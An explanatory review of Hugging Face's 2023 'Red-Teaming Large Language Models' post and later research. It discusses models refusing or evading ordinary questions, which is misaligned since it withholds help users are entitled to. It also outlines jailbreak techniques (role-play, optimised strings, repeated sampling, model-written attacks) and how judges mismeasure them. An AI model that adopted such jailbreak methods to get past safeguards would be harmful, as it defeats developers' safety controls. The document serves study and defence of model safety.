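# Hugging Face's 2023 post "Red-Teaming Large Language Models" and its open questions

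## What did the post say, and what evidence did it rest on?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of text, and most then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Red-teaming means trying to make such a model produce harmful output in order to find and fix its weaknesses. The name comes from military war games, in which a "red team" plays the enemy.

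On 24 February 2023 Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts openly available models and datasets, published *Red-Teaming Large Language Models*, a short introduction to the practice. Nazneen Rajani, Nathan Lambert and Lewis Tunstall wrote it for researchers and for developers who use the site, and ended by inviting both groups to collaborate. Eight days earlier, the New York Times had printed a conversation in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, declared its love for a reporter. The post links to that transcript and compares Sydney with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. It presents both as examples of what can happen when a company releases a model without thorough red-teaming.

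### The argument for shared red-teaming

Rajani and colleagues begin with known faults in language models, which can reveal personal information such as social security numbers and produce misinformation and hateful text. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, were prone to sexist output and bias against Muslims. Once developers know about such a fault, they can steer the model away from it. Red-teaming finds these faults, and developers generally use the results as training data.

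The post distinguishes red-teaming from adversarial attacks, an older form of test in machine learning. Both try to make a model produce output that nobody would want in practice, but a red-teaming prompt reads like ordinary language, while an adversarial attack may be unintelligible to a human reader. For example, a meaningless run of letters in front of a prompt can be enough to spoil a model's performance. This distinction has not held up well as terminology. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2025), a survey of the field by Lin, Mu and colleagues, defines an adversarial attack by the crafted changes it makes to a model's input, and researchers now use computer-optimised strings to get around chat models' refusals. An unintelligible string can therefore work as a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. The post treats "jailbreaking" as another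 word for red-teaming, but it is clearer to use "jailbreak" for the prompt and "red-teaming" for the whole search for weaknesses.

Much of that safety training takes the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People pick the better of two answers, and a second model, the preference model, learns from their choices to score new answers. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Rajani and colleagues write that models trained this way take more imagination to attack. Their main example is role-play, in which the attacker asks the model to speak as a malicious character.

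Red-teaming means imagining how a model might fail and searching through a vast number of possibilities, which takes people and computing power. A developer could save some of this effort by adding a classifier that detects risky prompts and triggers a canned reply, but the model would then avoid many questions, including some it should answer. The authors also expected the search to get harder as models gained abilities that nobody had explicitly trained into them. They wanted red teams to simulate "critical threat scenarios", their term for power-seeking, attempts to persuade people to harm themselves or others, and actions with physical results, such as ordering chemicals online.

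The post also argues that the only way to learn what a powerful model can do is to simulate every scenario that might end badly and observe the model in each. Nobody could do this in full. The post draws the more modest and more useful conclusion that what developers know about a model's safety depends on how strong their red-teaming was. A small organisation that cannot afford strong red-teaming would then release models it knows little about, which is the case for sharing data and methods among universities, companies and governments. The post points to three open datasets as a start: Meta's Bot Adversarial Dialogue, Anthropic's red-team attempts, and RealToxicityPrompts from the Allen Institute for AI.

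### Six findings and five directions

The post credits its findings to two papers of 2022, a large study by the AI company Anthropic and Perez, Huang and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, who used one model to write test questions for another. In paraphrase, the findings are these:

1. Giving a language model a few examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour does not make it harder to red-team than a plain one.
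2. Attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce harmful output, shows no clear trend with model size, except that RLHF models become harder to attack as they grow.
3. Models may learn to be harmless by being evasive, so helpfulness and harmlessness pull against each other.
4. People agree little on what counts as a successful attack.
5. Success rates differ between categories of harm, and non-violent categories have higher ones.
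6. Crowdworkers, people paid per task through an online platform, tend to write attacks from templates, and many of these are redundant.

Five directions for future work follow:

1. Build an open dataset of attacks on code generation, for instance requests for a program that knocks a website offline. None existed.
2. Design and carry out red-teaming for critical threat scenarios.
3. Share strategies and datasets, and perhaps join forces, because red-teaming uses so much computing power and human work.
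4. Measure the trade-off between evasiveness and helpfulness.
5. Set out the choices along that trade-off and explore the Pareto front, the set of options that nobody can improve on one measure without losing on another. The authors cite Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model against written principles, as a model for this.

### The study behind the findings

All six findings come from Anthropic's 2022 study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". The workers chose their own topics, and most conversations lasted four turns or fewer. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one.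 This gave the worker two chances to get a harmful reply and the researchers a labelled pair of replies. The instructions did not define "harmful", so workers used their own judgement.

The assistant ran on one of twelve models, which came in three sizes and four types. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was 2.7, 13 or 52 billion. The system assigned models at random, and the workers did not know which one they were attacking. They made 38,961 attacks, distributed as follows.

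| Model type | How it worked | Attacks at 2.7 billion | Attacks at 13 billion | Attacks at 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | One sample conversation, to make the model act as a chat partner | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | Fourteen sample conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless answers | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies; a preference model ranked them, and the worker saw the two least harmful | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
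| RLHF | The prompted model after further training to raise its preference-model score | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The cell with 17,739 attacks is so large because those conversations supplied the training data for the preference model. Rejection sampling and RLHF both use this model. RLHF uses it during training, so the extra computation happens once, while rejection sampling uses it every time someone asks a question, generating sixteen replies and discarding fourteen.

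Ganguli and colleagues measured the success of attacks in two ways. After each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0, "not successful", to 4, "very successful". The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and by the workers' own account about 35% of attacks succeeded. The preference model also scored each of the assistant's replies for harmlessness, taking into account the conversation up to that point, with higher scores meaning less harmful. The researchers kept the lowest score in each conversation, so a single bad reply determined the result.

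By the workers' ratings, models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, though the researchers suspected that this was largely because those models were evasive. The fourteen sample conversations made no discernible difference. This surprised the researchers, because the same examples had reduced toxic output in their earlier tests with fixed prompts, most of all in large models. They suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a person who keeps trying. Those prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that the post recommends for red-teaming.

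### Larger models and RLHF

The post's finding about model size calls for more caution than its wording suggests. The workers' ratings, which are the study's measure of attack success, show no clear trend with size for any type of model, including RLHF models. The trend for RLHF models appears only in the harmlessness score, which RLHF trains models to raise, as a footnote in the paper states. The better scores of larger models therefore show at least that these models learn to satisfy the preference model more thoroughly, but they don't establish that people find larger models harder to attack.

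The score has some value as evidence. It falls as the workers' ratings of success rise, though with a wide scatter. Rejection sampling picks replies by the same kind of score, and it improved safety enough for the workers to notice. But the claim that RLHF models become harder to red-team as they get larger rests on the score alone. Ganguli and colleagues also checked whether some workers' greater skill, or their choice of more harmful topics, could explain the results, and found that the main patterns survived. That check was needed because about 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, but it doesn't resolve the circularity. The paper's abstract and the short summary Anthropic issued with it both state the trend without specifying which measure it comes from, so the problem did not start with Rajani, Lambert and Tunstall.

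These results are now mainly of historical interest. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that three model sizes are few for a trend, and they call the correlation in the Anthropic study weak. They tested models from under 10 million to about 12 billion parameters in one family and from 0.5 to 14 billion in another, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam it succeeded more often against a model fifty times larger. In the one test that used safety-trained chat models, robustness improved steadily with size. Howe and colleagues think the safety training explains this, because larger models needed fewer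 examples when they trained them to resist attacks.

How much a larger model resists attack also depends on the kind of attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the computing power an attacker needs to succeed half the time. For attacks that a computer optimises step by step, that amount was about twenty times higher for a model with 7 billion parameters than for one with 0.5 billion. For attacks built from ready-made templates, which need little computing power, it was less than three times higher. The template attacks still succeeded against the larger model more than nine times in ten when the attacker had ten tries, so an attacker would have good reason to choose them.

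Among the leading commercial systems, general ability is a poor guide to safety. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the difference to the effort developers put into building and testing their defences. Its experts had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tried, but this took ten minutes for one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four frontier models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the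 attacks, while breaking those of either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. If the post's second finding is read as a forecast that growth plus RLHF would make models safe from attack, it was wrong about two of the four models.

### Which harms were easiest to elicit

The fifth finding, on categories of harm, is half right. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers tag a random sample of 1,000 conversations by the topic of the attack, using up to two of twenty tags for each. Half the conversations were with the 52-billion-parameter prompted model and half with the RLHF model of the same size. The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, "non violent unethical behavior" such as lying and cheating, and bullying and harassment. Of these five, attacks tagged as non-violent unethical behaviour had the relatively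 higher success rate. The researchers suggest this may be because such attacks are subtler.

The post treats the name of one tag as a whole class and applies this finding to non-violent harms in general. But the paper reports no such advantage for discrimination or offensive language, which are also normally non-violent.

A map of all the attacks in the same paper points the other way. The researchers placed conversations with similar content close together and coloured each by the worker's own rating. Requests for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to draw out offensive language. Neither result is strong, because the tags cover about 3% of the data and only two of the twelve models, and the map depends on researchers inspecting clusters and naming them by hand. Together they support the first half of the finding, that success varies with the kind of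 harm, but give no reason to believe that the difference is between violent and non-violent harms.

Both analyses were limited to attacks the workers had thought to try, and many attacks were tagged "Other". In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found successful role-play attacks that were missing from the released data. The researchers also noticed no attacks on the models' ability to write code, a gap the post lists first among its future directions. Some workers asked for instructions on making weapons or drugs, but the researchers could not tell whether those workers knew enough to judge the answers.

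## How can red teams avoid repeating themselves, and can they share the cost?

The attacks in Anthropic's study were repetitive because of how workers were paid. Ganguli and colleagues paid most workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every set of five conversations, whatever the conversations contained. Workers who finished sets faster earned more per hour, and templates were a fast way to finish them. In the paper's example, a worker asks for an insulting term that starts with a given letter, then changes the target and the letter and asks again. The researchers told workers to be creative and made them write down a plan before each attack, but neither rule affected their pay. A small group of workers wrote most of the attacks, so a few who relied on templates could have a large effect on the dataset.

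Hourly pay would have removed the reason to hurry. Online safety professionals had advised Anthropic to pay for time, because quotas add to the stress of handling harmful material. The company paid hourly rates to the people who reviewed conversations and to 17 attackers recruited through the freelance platform Upwork. It paid the other attackers by the set. But hourly pay doesn't reward originality either, and the work would still have been slow and expensive.

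### Using a model to write the attacks

Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, replaced the human attackers with a language model. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the method had three steps:

1. Gopher, in a separate role, wrote test questions by continuing a short prompt that began a list of questions to ask someone.
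2. The chatbot answered each question.
3. A classifier, a smaller model that the researchers had trained to recognise offensive replies, picked out the harmful answers.

This "zero-shot" version, in which the question-writing model saw no examples of successful attacks, produced 500,000 different questions. Of these, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of the questions people wrote for Meta's Bot Adversarial Dialogue dataset. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that people and models find different faults and complement each other.

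To get a higher success rate, the team trained the question-writing model with reinforcement learning, rewarding questions that drew offensive replies. The rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". The model had settled on one pattern that worked, asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. A developer can learn a lot about one weakness from such results, but little about any other.

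The researchers had expected training to narrow the questions and had included a safeguard, the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case how far the model's choice of next words had moved from its choices before this training. Training minimised a weighted sum:

loss = α × KL penalty + (1 − α) × reinforcement-learning loss

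A larger α keeps the model closer to its original, more varied output. The "invisible" questions came from the lowest setting, α = 0.3. At α = 0.4, the questions were about as varied as the human-written ones in Meta's dataset and about as good at drawing offensive replies.

The team measured variety with Self-BLEU, which is based on BLEU, a metric devised to grade machine translation. BLEU scores the overlap between two texts by the short runs of words they share. The team scored each question against 1,000 others from the same method and kept the highest score. A high Self-BLEU score means that many questions have a near-copy elsewhere in the set.

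Difficulty trades off against variety because the reward depended only on success. Once one pattern works, repeating it earns more reward than trying something new, much as a crowdworker earned more by reusing a template.

The same thing happens with newer models. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to attack a smaller one while the smaller one trained to resist. By the end of three runs, the attacks had kept only 61% to 63% of their initial variety, measured by how much attempts at the same harmful request differed in meaning. Success against the original version of the defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The decline in variety was uneven, and in two runs variety rose at first. Tava saw interim results before deciding when to stop, which makes the exact figures less certain, but all three runs ended with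 almost the same share of their initial variety.

An attacker can break many scenarios with a single technique, as *AutoPI* (2026) points out, so researchers have begun to score sets of attacks on coverage and variety as well as success. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) count the distinct topics among the successful attacks in each category of harm. When they showed their attacking model an earlier success and asked for a different topic, the average count rose from 196 to 225, but the success rate fell from 21% to 16%. They report that further training can improve both at once if developers first remove near-duplicates from the training examples. Repetition therefore seems to depend largely on what the training rewards, which developers can change.

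### Variety in intent, tactics and people

Self-BLEU compares only words. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) adds two other kinds of variety: the harm a request aims at, and the tactic it uses to get past a model's safety training. Among the seven datasets it compares, Anthropic's attacks tie for the best Self-BLEU score, so either templates made up a small part of the data or Self-BLEU detects them poorly. Anthropic's attacks do much worse on tactics. For each of the ten tactics compared, the share of Anthropic's attacks that used it was the lowest or second lowest of the seven datasets.

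Wu and colleagues started from 14 categories of harm to build a more varied dataset. They used an uncensored model to generate scenarios for each category, then characters who might appear in them, then people those characters might know. The model then wrote harmful requests in each character's voice. For one version of the dataset, the researchers also rewrote the requests with six known jailbreak methods and kept 18,773 examples. Another model wrote a safe answer to each request so that developers could use the pairs as training data.

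The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on 3,000 examples from each dataset. They report an attack success rate 20% lower, in relative terms, with their data than with the next best dataset. This overstates the advantage, because their data had a clear lead on only three of seven tests. Two of those used jailbreak methods that also appear in the training data, and the third consisted of TRIDENT's own requests. On each of the other four, at least one rival dataset did as well or better.

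Better evidence comes from experiments that reduced one kind of variety at a time. After training on requests that all used the same jailbreak method, the model gave extremely harmful answers to 26% or 30% of the prompts in an outside collection of jailbreaks, depending on the method. With mixed methods the figure was 20%, and with no safety training it was 49%. A model trained on only two categories of harm resisted those two slightly better than a model with broad training, but did worse on the rest. So training on repetitive data leaves a model more vulnerable to the harms and tactics that the data leaves out.

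A wider range of human attackers might also help. Of the 115 Anthropic workers who answered a survey, 94 described themselves as white and one as Hispanic, and none gave an age under 25. The answers were anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether people's backgrounds affected their attacks. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research suggesting that backgrounds do matter. They had a model rewrite attacks from the viewpoint of invented people, including a political strategist and a yoga instructor. This achieved higher success rates than an existing automated method without losing variety.

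Deng and colleagues acknowledge that invented people only approximate real ones, so they also built a tool in which human testers write the characters and work with the model. In a study with 11 industry practitioners, the tool's suggestions led participants to explore attacks they would not have thought of themselves. This result is encouraging for the tool, but it is little evidence of what a more varied group of people would find.

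### Open datasets

Good attacks are expensive to collect. Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of Anthropic's crowdworkers at $60,000 or more, and thought that engineering and computing would raise the total at least tenfold. Rajani, Lambert and Tunstall wanted organisations to share the cost. One of the three datasets they listed was Meta's Bot Adversarial Dialogue, a set of about 5,000 conversations. DeepMind's researchers had already used it to train their classifier, so their automated method still relied on human attacks that another company had paid for. Anthropic's dataset was roughly eight times as large and covered much bigger models.

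Anthropic published its reasons for and against releasing the attacks. It argued that other researchers could use them to build safety classifiers and automated red-teaming methods, and that few could afford to collect such data themselves. Meta's release had proved useful, and Anthropic wanted to strengthen the norm of sharing. The main risk was that somebody could train a deliberately harmful model on the data. The attacks might also reveal weaknesses in other deployed systems, upset readers, or give critics embarrassing examples.

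The first worry was that someone could use the dataset to train a harmful model. In June 2022 an independent researcher had trained a model on posts from 4chan, a message board notorious for racism, and put it online. Anthropic consulted academics and representatives of three other companies, who generally favoured release, and published the dataset that August after filtering out possible personal information. Ganguli and colleagues would have preferred to discuss the decision in a neutral forum, but none existed.

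Many more datasets followed. Those that Wu and colleagues compare include collections of model-written attacks and real conversations between users and ChatGPT. However, most requests in the six older datasets fall into a few categories, such as violent crime, non-violent crime and sexual content. Sharing has given developers more data, but the data may not cover the harms they need to test for.

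Organisations can also share tools that let others generate attacks suited to their own models. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, which uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. Hu et al. and Deng et al. have released their code too.

### Joint exercises

In August 2023 Hugging Face took part in a public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI had also agreed to open their models to attack. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Hugging Face and DEFCON 31 (August 2023) on Red Teaming ChatGPT* (2023), the organisers would lend participants laptops, Scale AI would provide the testing platform, and participants would disclose flaws under the security industry's usual rules. The White House supported the event. Sven Cattell, founder of the AI Village, which hosted it, complained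 that companies' own red teams had worked largely in private and said many more people needed to learn red teaming.

The 2024 follow-up was more methodical. The first event had concentrated on finding individual prompts that worked, while the second examined how people report flaws in a single model, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Participants looked for problems missing from the model card, a document that describes what a model can do and where it falls short. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, one claim on the card was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions. Outsiders can test a specific claim like this, and showing that the model does not meet it is more informative than finding one successful prompt.

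In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models, after relaxing some external safeguards. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at protecting hidden instructions but less resistant to jailbreaks than its own o3 and o4-mini. In one jailbreak test, though, the Claude models matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's errors.

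The exercise also showed that sharing attacks can mislead, because attacks developed against one model can make another look safer than it is. In one test, OpenAI took conversations that human red-teamers had developed to exploit weaknesses in particular OpenAI models and replayed the same messages to Claude. Claude did better than o3. OpenAI had expected this, since the attacks targeted its own models and Claude might have weaknesses that the test did not reach. Some attacks do transfer well, however. Hu and colleagues developed attacks on small open models and found that most also worked on the larger systems they were meant for.

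The two companies shared ideas more than costs, because each still had to run its own tests. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as arguing that no single team could explore every useful test. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run but wanted standard tools, and saw a role here for independent evaluators such as the US and British government institutes. The US standards agency NIST reported that those institutes had already tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024, running separate but complementary tests. FAR.AI's 2026 leaderboard went further towards a common standard, because one outside organisation ran every test.

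Competitions may better suit smaller developers, whom the post most wanted to help. *PurpCorn-PLAN PurpCode Reasoning for Safer Code Generation* describes a competition on malicious code in which five university red teams attacked models from five developer teams over four tournaments. The developers got fresh attacks on their own models without recruiting the attackers.

### Reasons to withhold results

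Ganguli and colleagues warned that most organisations have strong reasons to keep their results private, including embarrassment, and that the problem would grow as models became more capable. Tava's experiment shows one way to respond to the risk of misuse. It used public models and benchmarks and released numerical summaries, but kept the attacks, the answers and the trained attacker private. This prevents others from reusing the attacks, but also from reading them to see how they became repetitive.

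Publishing attacks can also make them less reliable as tests. Hu and colleagues note that a developer may train a model on a fixed public list of harmful requests until the model has memorised them, so a higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer. This is a good reason to keep some attacks private for testing, but only a weak reason to withhold them all, because old attacks are still useful as training data.

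Secrecy harms everyone who must rely on a company's assurances. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) accepts that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but objects to presenting it as a cure for every risk, which it says verges on "security theater", a display of protection that does little to protect anyone. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, add that red-teaming has entered policy and regulation while outsiders know far too little about the work.

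Even modest disclosure makes it easier to judge how thorough red-teaming was. Rajani and colleagues could warn about template attacks because Ganguli and colleagues had described them and explained how the pay encouraged them. If Anthropic had reported only the size of its red team and the number of attacks, the work would have looked more thorough than it was.

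## What counts as a successful attack, and what as a needless refusal?

A success rate depends on somebody deciding which attacks succeeded. To find out how far people agree on this, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rate the attack on the same scale from 0 to 4 that the attackers had used. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce:

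κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same rating, averaged over all conversations. Chance agreement is the share of pairs that would match if raters used each rating as often as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A negative value means that raters systematically disagree, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research.

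Fleiss' kappa was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, counting a 3 or 4 as a success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. The first rise comes partly from the measure itself, because Fleiss' kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as being as far apart as a 0 and a 4.

Suppose that raters call 35% of attacks successful, as the attackers did. Two people answering at random in these proportions would both say yes 12.25% of the time and both say no 42.25% of the time, so they would agree on 54.5% of attacks. A kappa of 0.49 means that agreement is 49% of the way from this chance level to 100%. Two raters would therefore agree on about 77% of attacks and disagree on nearly one in four. Ganguli and colleagues call their results "poor to fair", and the post does the same, but a common scale for kappa labels anything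 from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate.

Some of this disagreement was predictable, because people differ over what is offensive and had no definition of "harmful" to follow. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in specialist organisations for attacks that only an expert could judge, or letting workers flag them.

Raters agree more when the question is narrower. In *JailMeter* (2026), three people judged whether a reply gave a complete, clear and relevant answer to a malicious question, and their kappa was 0.86. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a broader definition and counts a reply as harmful even if its instructions are incomplete, heavily caveated and would not work. An incomplete answer would therefore be a failed attack in the first study and a successful one in the second. High agreement shows that raters can apply a rule consistently, but it doesn't show that the rule is the right one.

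### When success rates can be compared

Even if raters agreed perfectly, two success rates might measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of Microsoft Research, set out two conditions for comparing such rates. The quantities behind the rates must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the rates must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). They draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

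Studies of jailbreaks often do something similar with the number of tries. One team tested a method that varies the settings a model uses to choose its words. The team reported that it succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an established method that adds a computer-optimised string to the request. The new method had 392 tries at each request and needed only one success, while the older method was scored on a single reply. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

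Chouldechova and colleagues then showed that repetition alone can often succeed. They sent each harmful request, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with a setting that makes its replies more random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, while most of the others scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges.

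The two papers behind the post measure success differently. Anthropic's 35% is the share of whole conversations that the attackers themselves judged successful, while DeepMind's 3.7% is the share of single questions that a classifier judged successful. The figures therefore don't show that people are ten times better at red-teaming than models.

The requests may also be a poor test. The study of 17 methods used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one only asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Answers to the other nine still raise the attack success rate, even though they wouldn't clearly break the policy.

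Errors by the judge can make equally safe systems look different. On average, the measured rate is

measured rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Their figures imply that, on the first system, the judge catches 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks much less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Researchers should therefore report a judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method, but they rarely do.

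### Models as judges

These errors matter more now that language models do most of the judging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports human labels for 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The replies came from four open models under five kinds of attack. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Four other judges did little better than chance on a selection in which half the replies were harmful. In one example, correcting for false alarms moved an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries at each request from the highest success rate to the lowest.

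Judges would do better on an ordinary mix of replies. The researchers left out every reply that the first judge had rated safe, including most of the plain refusals, so their results describe hard cases and don't show how many harmful replies a judge misses. But hard cases are common in red-teaming, because an attack that tries thousands of times will eventually find replies that the judge gets wrong.

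Other recent figures vary widely. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newly published judges differed by about 30% on the success rate of the same attacks against two of the models. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports closer agreement on cases its researchers had chosen for their difficulty. They agreed with a model judge 91% of the time on whether a reply fulfilled a dangerous request, but only 79% on whether it refused a harmless one (0.82 and 0.58 after correction for chance). The samples were small, at 80 and 104 replies, but they suggest that a needless refusal can be harder to recognise than a successful attack.

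### How raters rewarded evasion

Anthropic's early models often refused needlessly because their preference model had learned from crowdworkers who picked the more harmful of two replies. A canned "I can't answer that" is rarely the more harmful reply, so models could score well by giving it often. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that an earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions and, after one objectionable request, could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

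Their remedy was to train a model that always engages with a harmful request and explains its objections. Constitutional AI replaces people's judgements of harm with a short list of written principles, and works as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt from a red-team attack, often harmfully.
2. The researchers give it a principle, chosen at random from sixteen, and ask it to criticise its answer and then rewrite it. They do this four times for each prompt.
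3. They train a new model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model picks the better one according to a principle.
5. A preference model learns from these choices and from people's judgements of helpfulness, and its scores guide a final round of reinforcement learning.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the first answer recommends an app. The rewritten answer says that doing so would invade the neighbour's privacy and warns of legal trouble. The method also used 42,496 shared attack prompts from Anthropic's human red-teaming and another 140,335 that a model wrote in imitation of them.

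Bai and colleagues found that the resulting model was almost never evasive. But with too much training, it became harsh or added stock reassurances, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" when they had asked about something else.

### Reading the Pareto front

Three invented models, each scored out of 100 for helpfulness and harmlessness, illustrate how a Pareto front works. Model A scores 90 for helpfulness and 60 for harmlessness, model B scores 70 and 85, and model C scores 65 and 75. B beats C on both, so it dominates C, and nobody has a reason to choose C. A and B form the Pareto front. Moving from A to B gains 25 points of harmlessness but loses 20 points of helpfulness, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the developer values.

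Now suppose that B gets its high harmlessness score from canned refusals, and the raters begin to mark these down, so its score falls from 85 to 70. C now has the highest harmlessness score of the three and joins the front, although none of the models has changed.

Constitutional AI, the post's own example, plots its models' harmlessness against their helpfulness. Bai and colleagues scored both with Elo, a rating system from chess, based on crowdworkers' choices between pairs of replies. Each curve follows one model through its training. The models trained on human feedback show a trade-off between the two, while the constitutional models are more harmless at any given level of helpfulness.

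But the researchers had told these raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. They had given no such instruction when they collected the human judgements of harm used to train the older models, so the raters scored those models by a standard that their training had not included.

The effect appears in the model trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its harmlessness score in the comparisons fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because it had become more evasive. The same model improved on a separate automatic scale of how harmful its replies were. "Harmlessness" on the plot thus partly measures how politely and openly a model refuses. That is worth measuring, but the plot can't show how much of the constitutional models' lead came from doing less harm.

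### Helping within limits

Explaining a refusal doesn't help someone who had a good reason to ask. This matters most for dual-use requests, whose answers could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI report that the company's o3 model gave full technical details in answer to one question about igniting a firework compound, but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. The model had been trained to judge the user's intent, which is easy to disguise.

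OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge its own answer instead. For each reply, one model scores safety from 0 to 1 and another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. To take made-up scores, a curt refusal might get 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, and earn 0.1, while a reply that withholds the dangerous details but offers useful alternatives might earn 0.6. The model therefore earns more by offering safe help than by refusing curtly, and it loses less for a minor breach of the rules than for a serious one.

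To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusals and one with safe-completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale when the request was malicious. Part of that last gain comes from the scale, on which any flat refusal gets the lowest mark.

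Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. On these measures, the new training improved helpfulness without a loss of safety. GPT-5 also did better than o3 on both safety and helpfulness, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this to provide much evidence about the method.

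Models still have much room to improve on an independent test. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built *OpenSafeIntent* from 115 tasks, each with benign, dual-use and malicious versions, and tested 20 models on it. They too multiplied helpfulness by safety, but scored safety as either 0 or 1. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56, and the average for all the models was 0.42. A perfect score isn't realistic, since there is often little a model can safely do for a malicious request, but scores on the dual-use versions alone were not much better.

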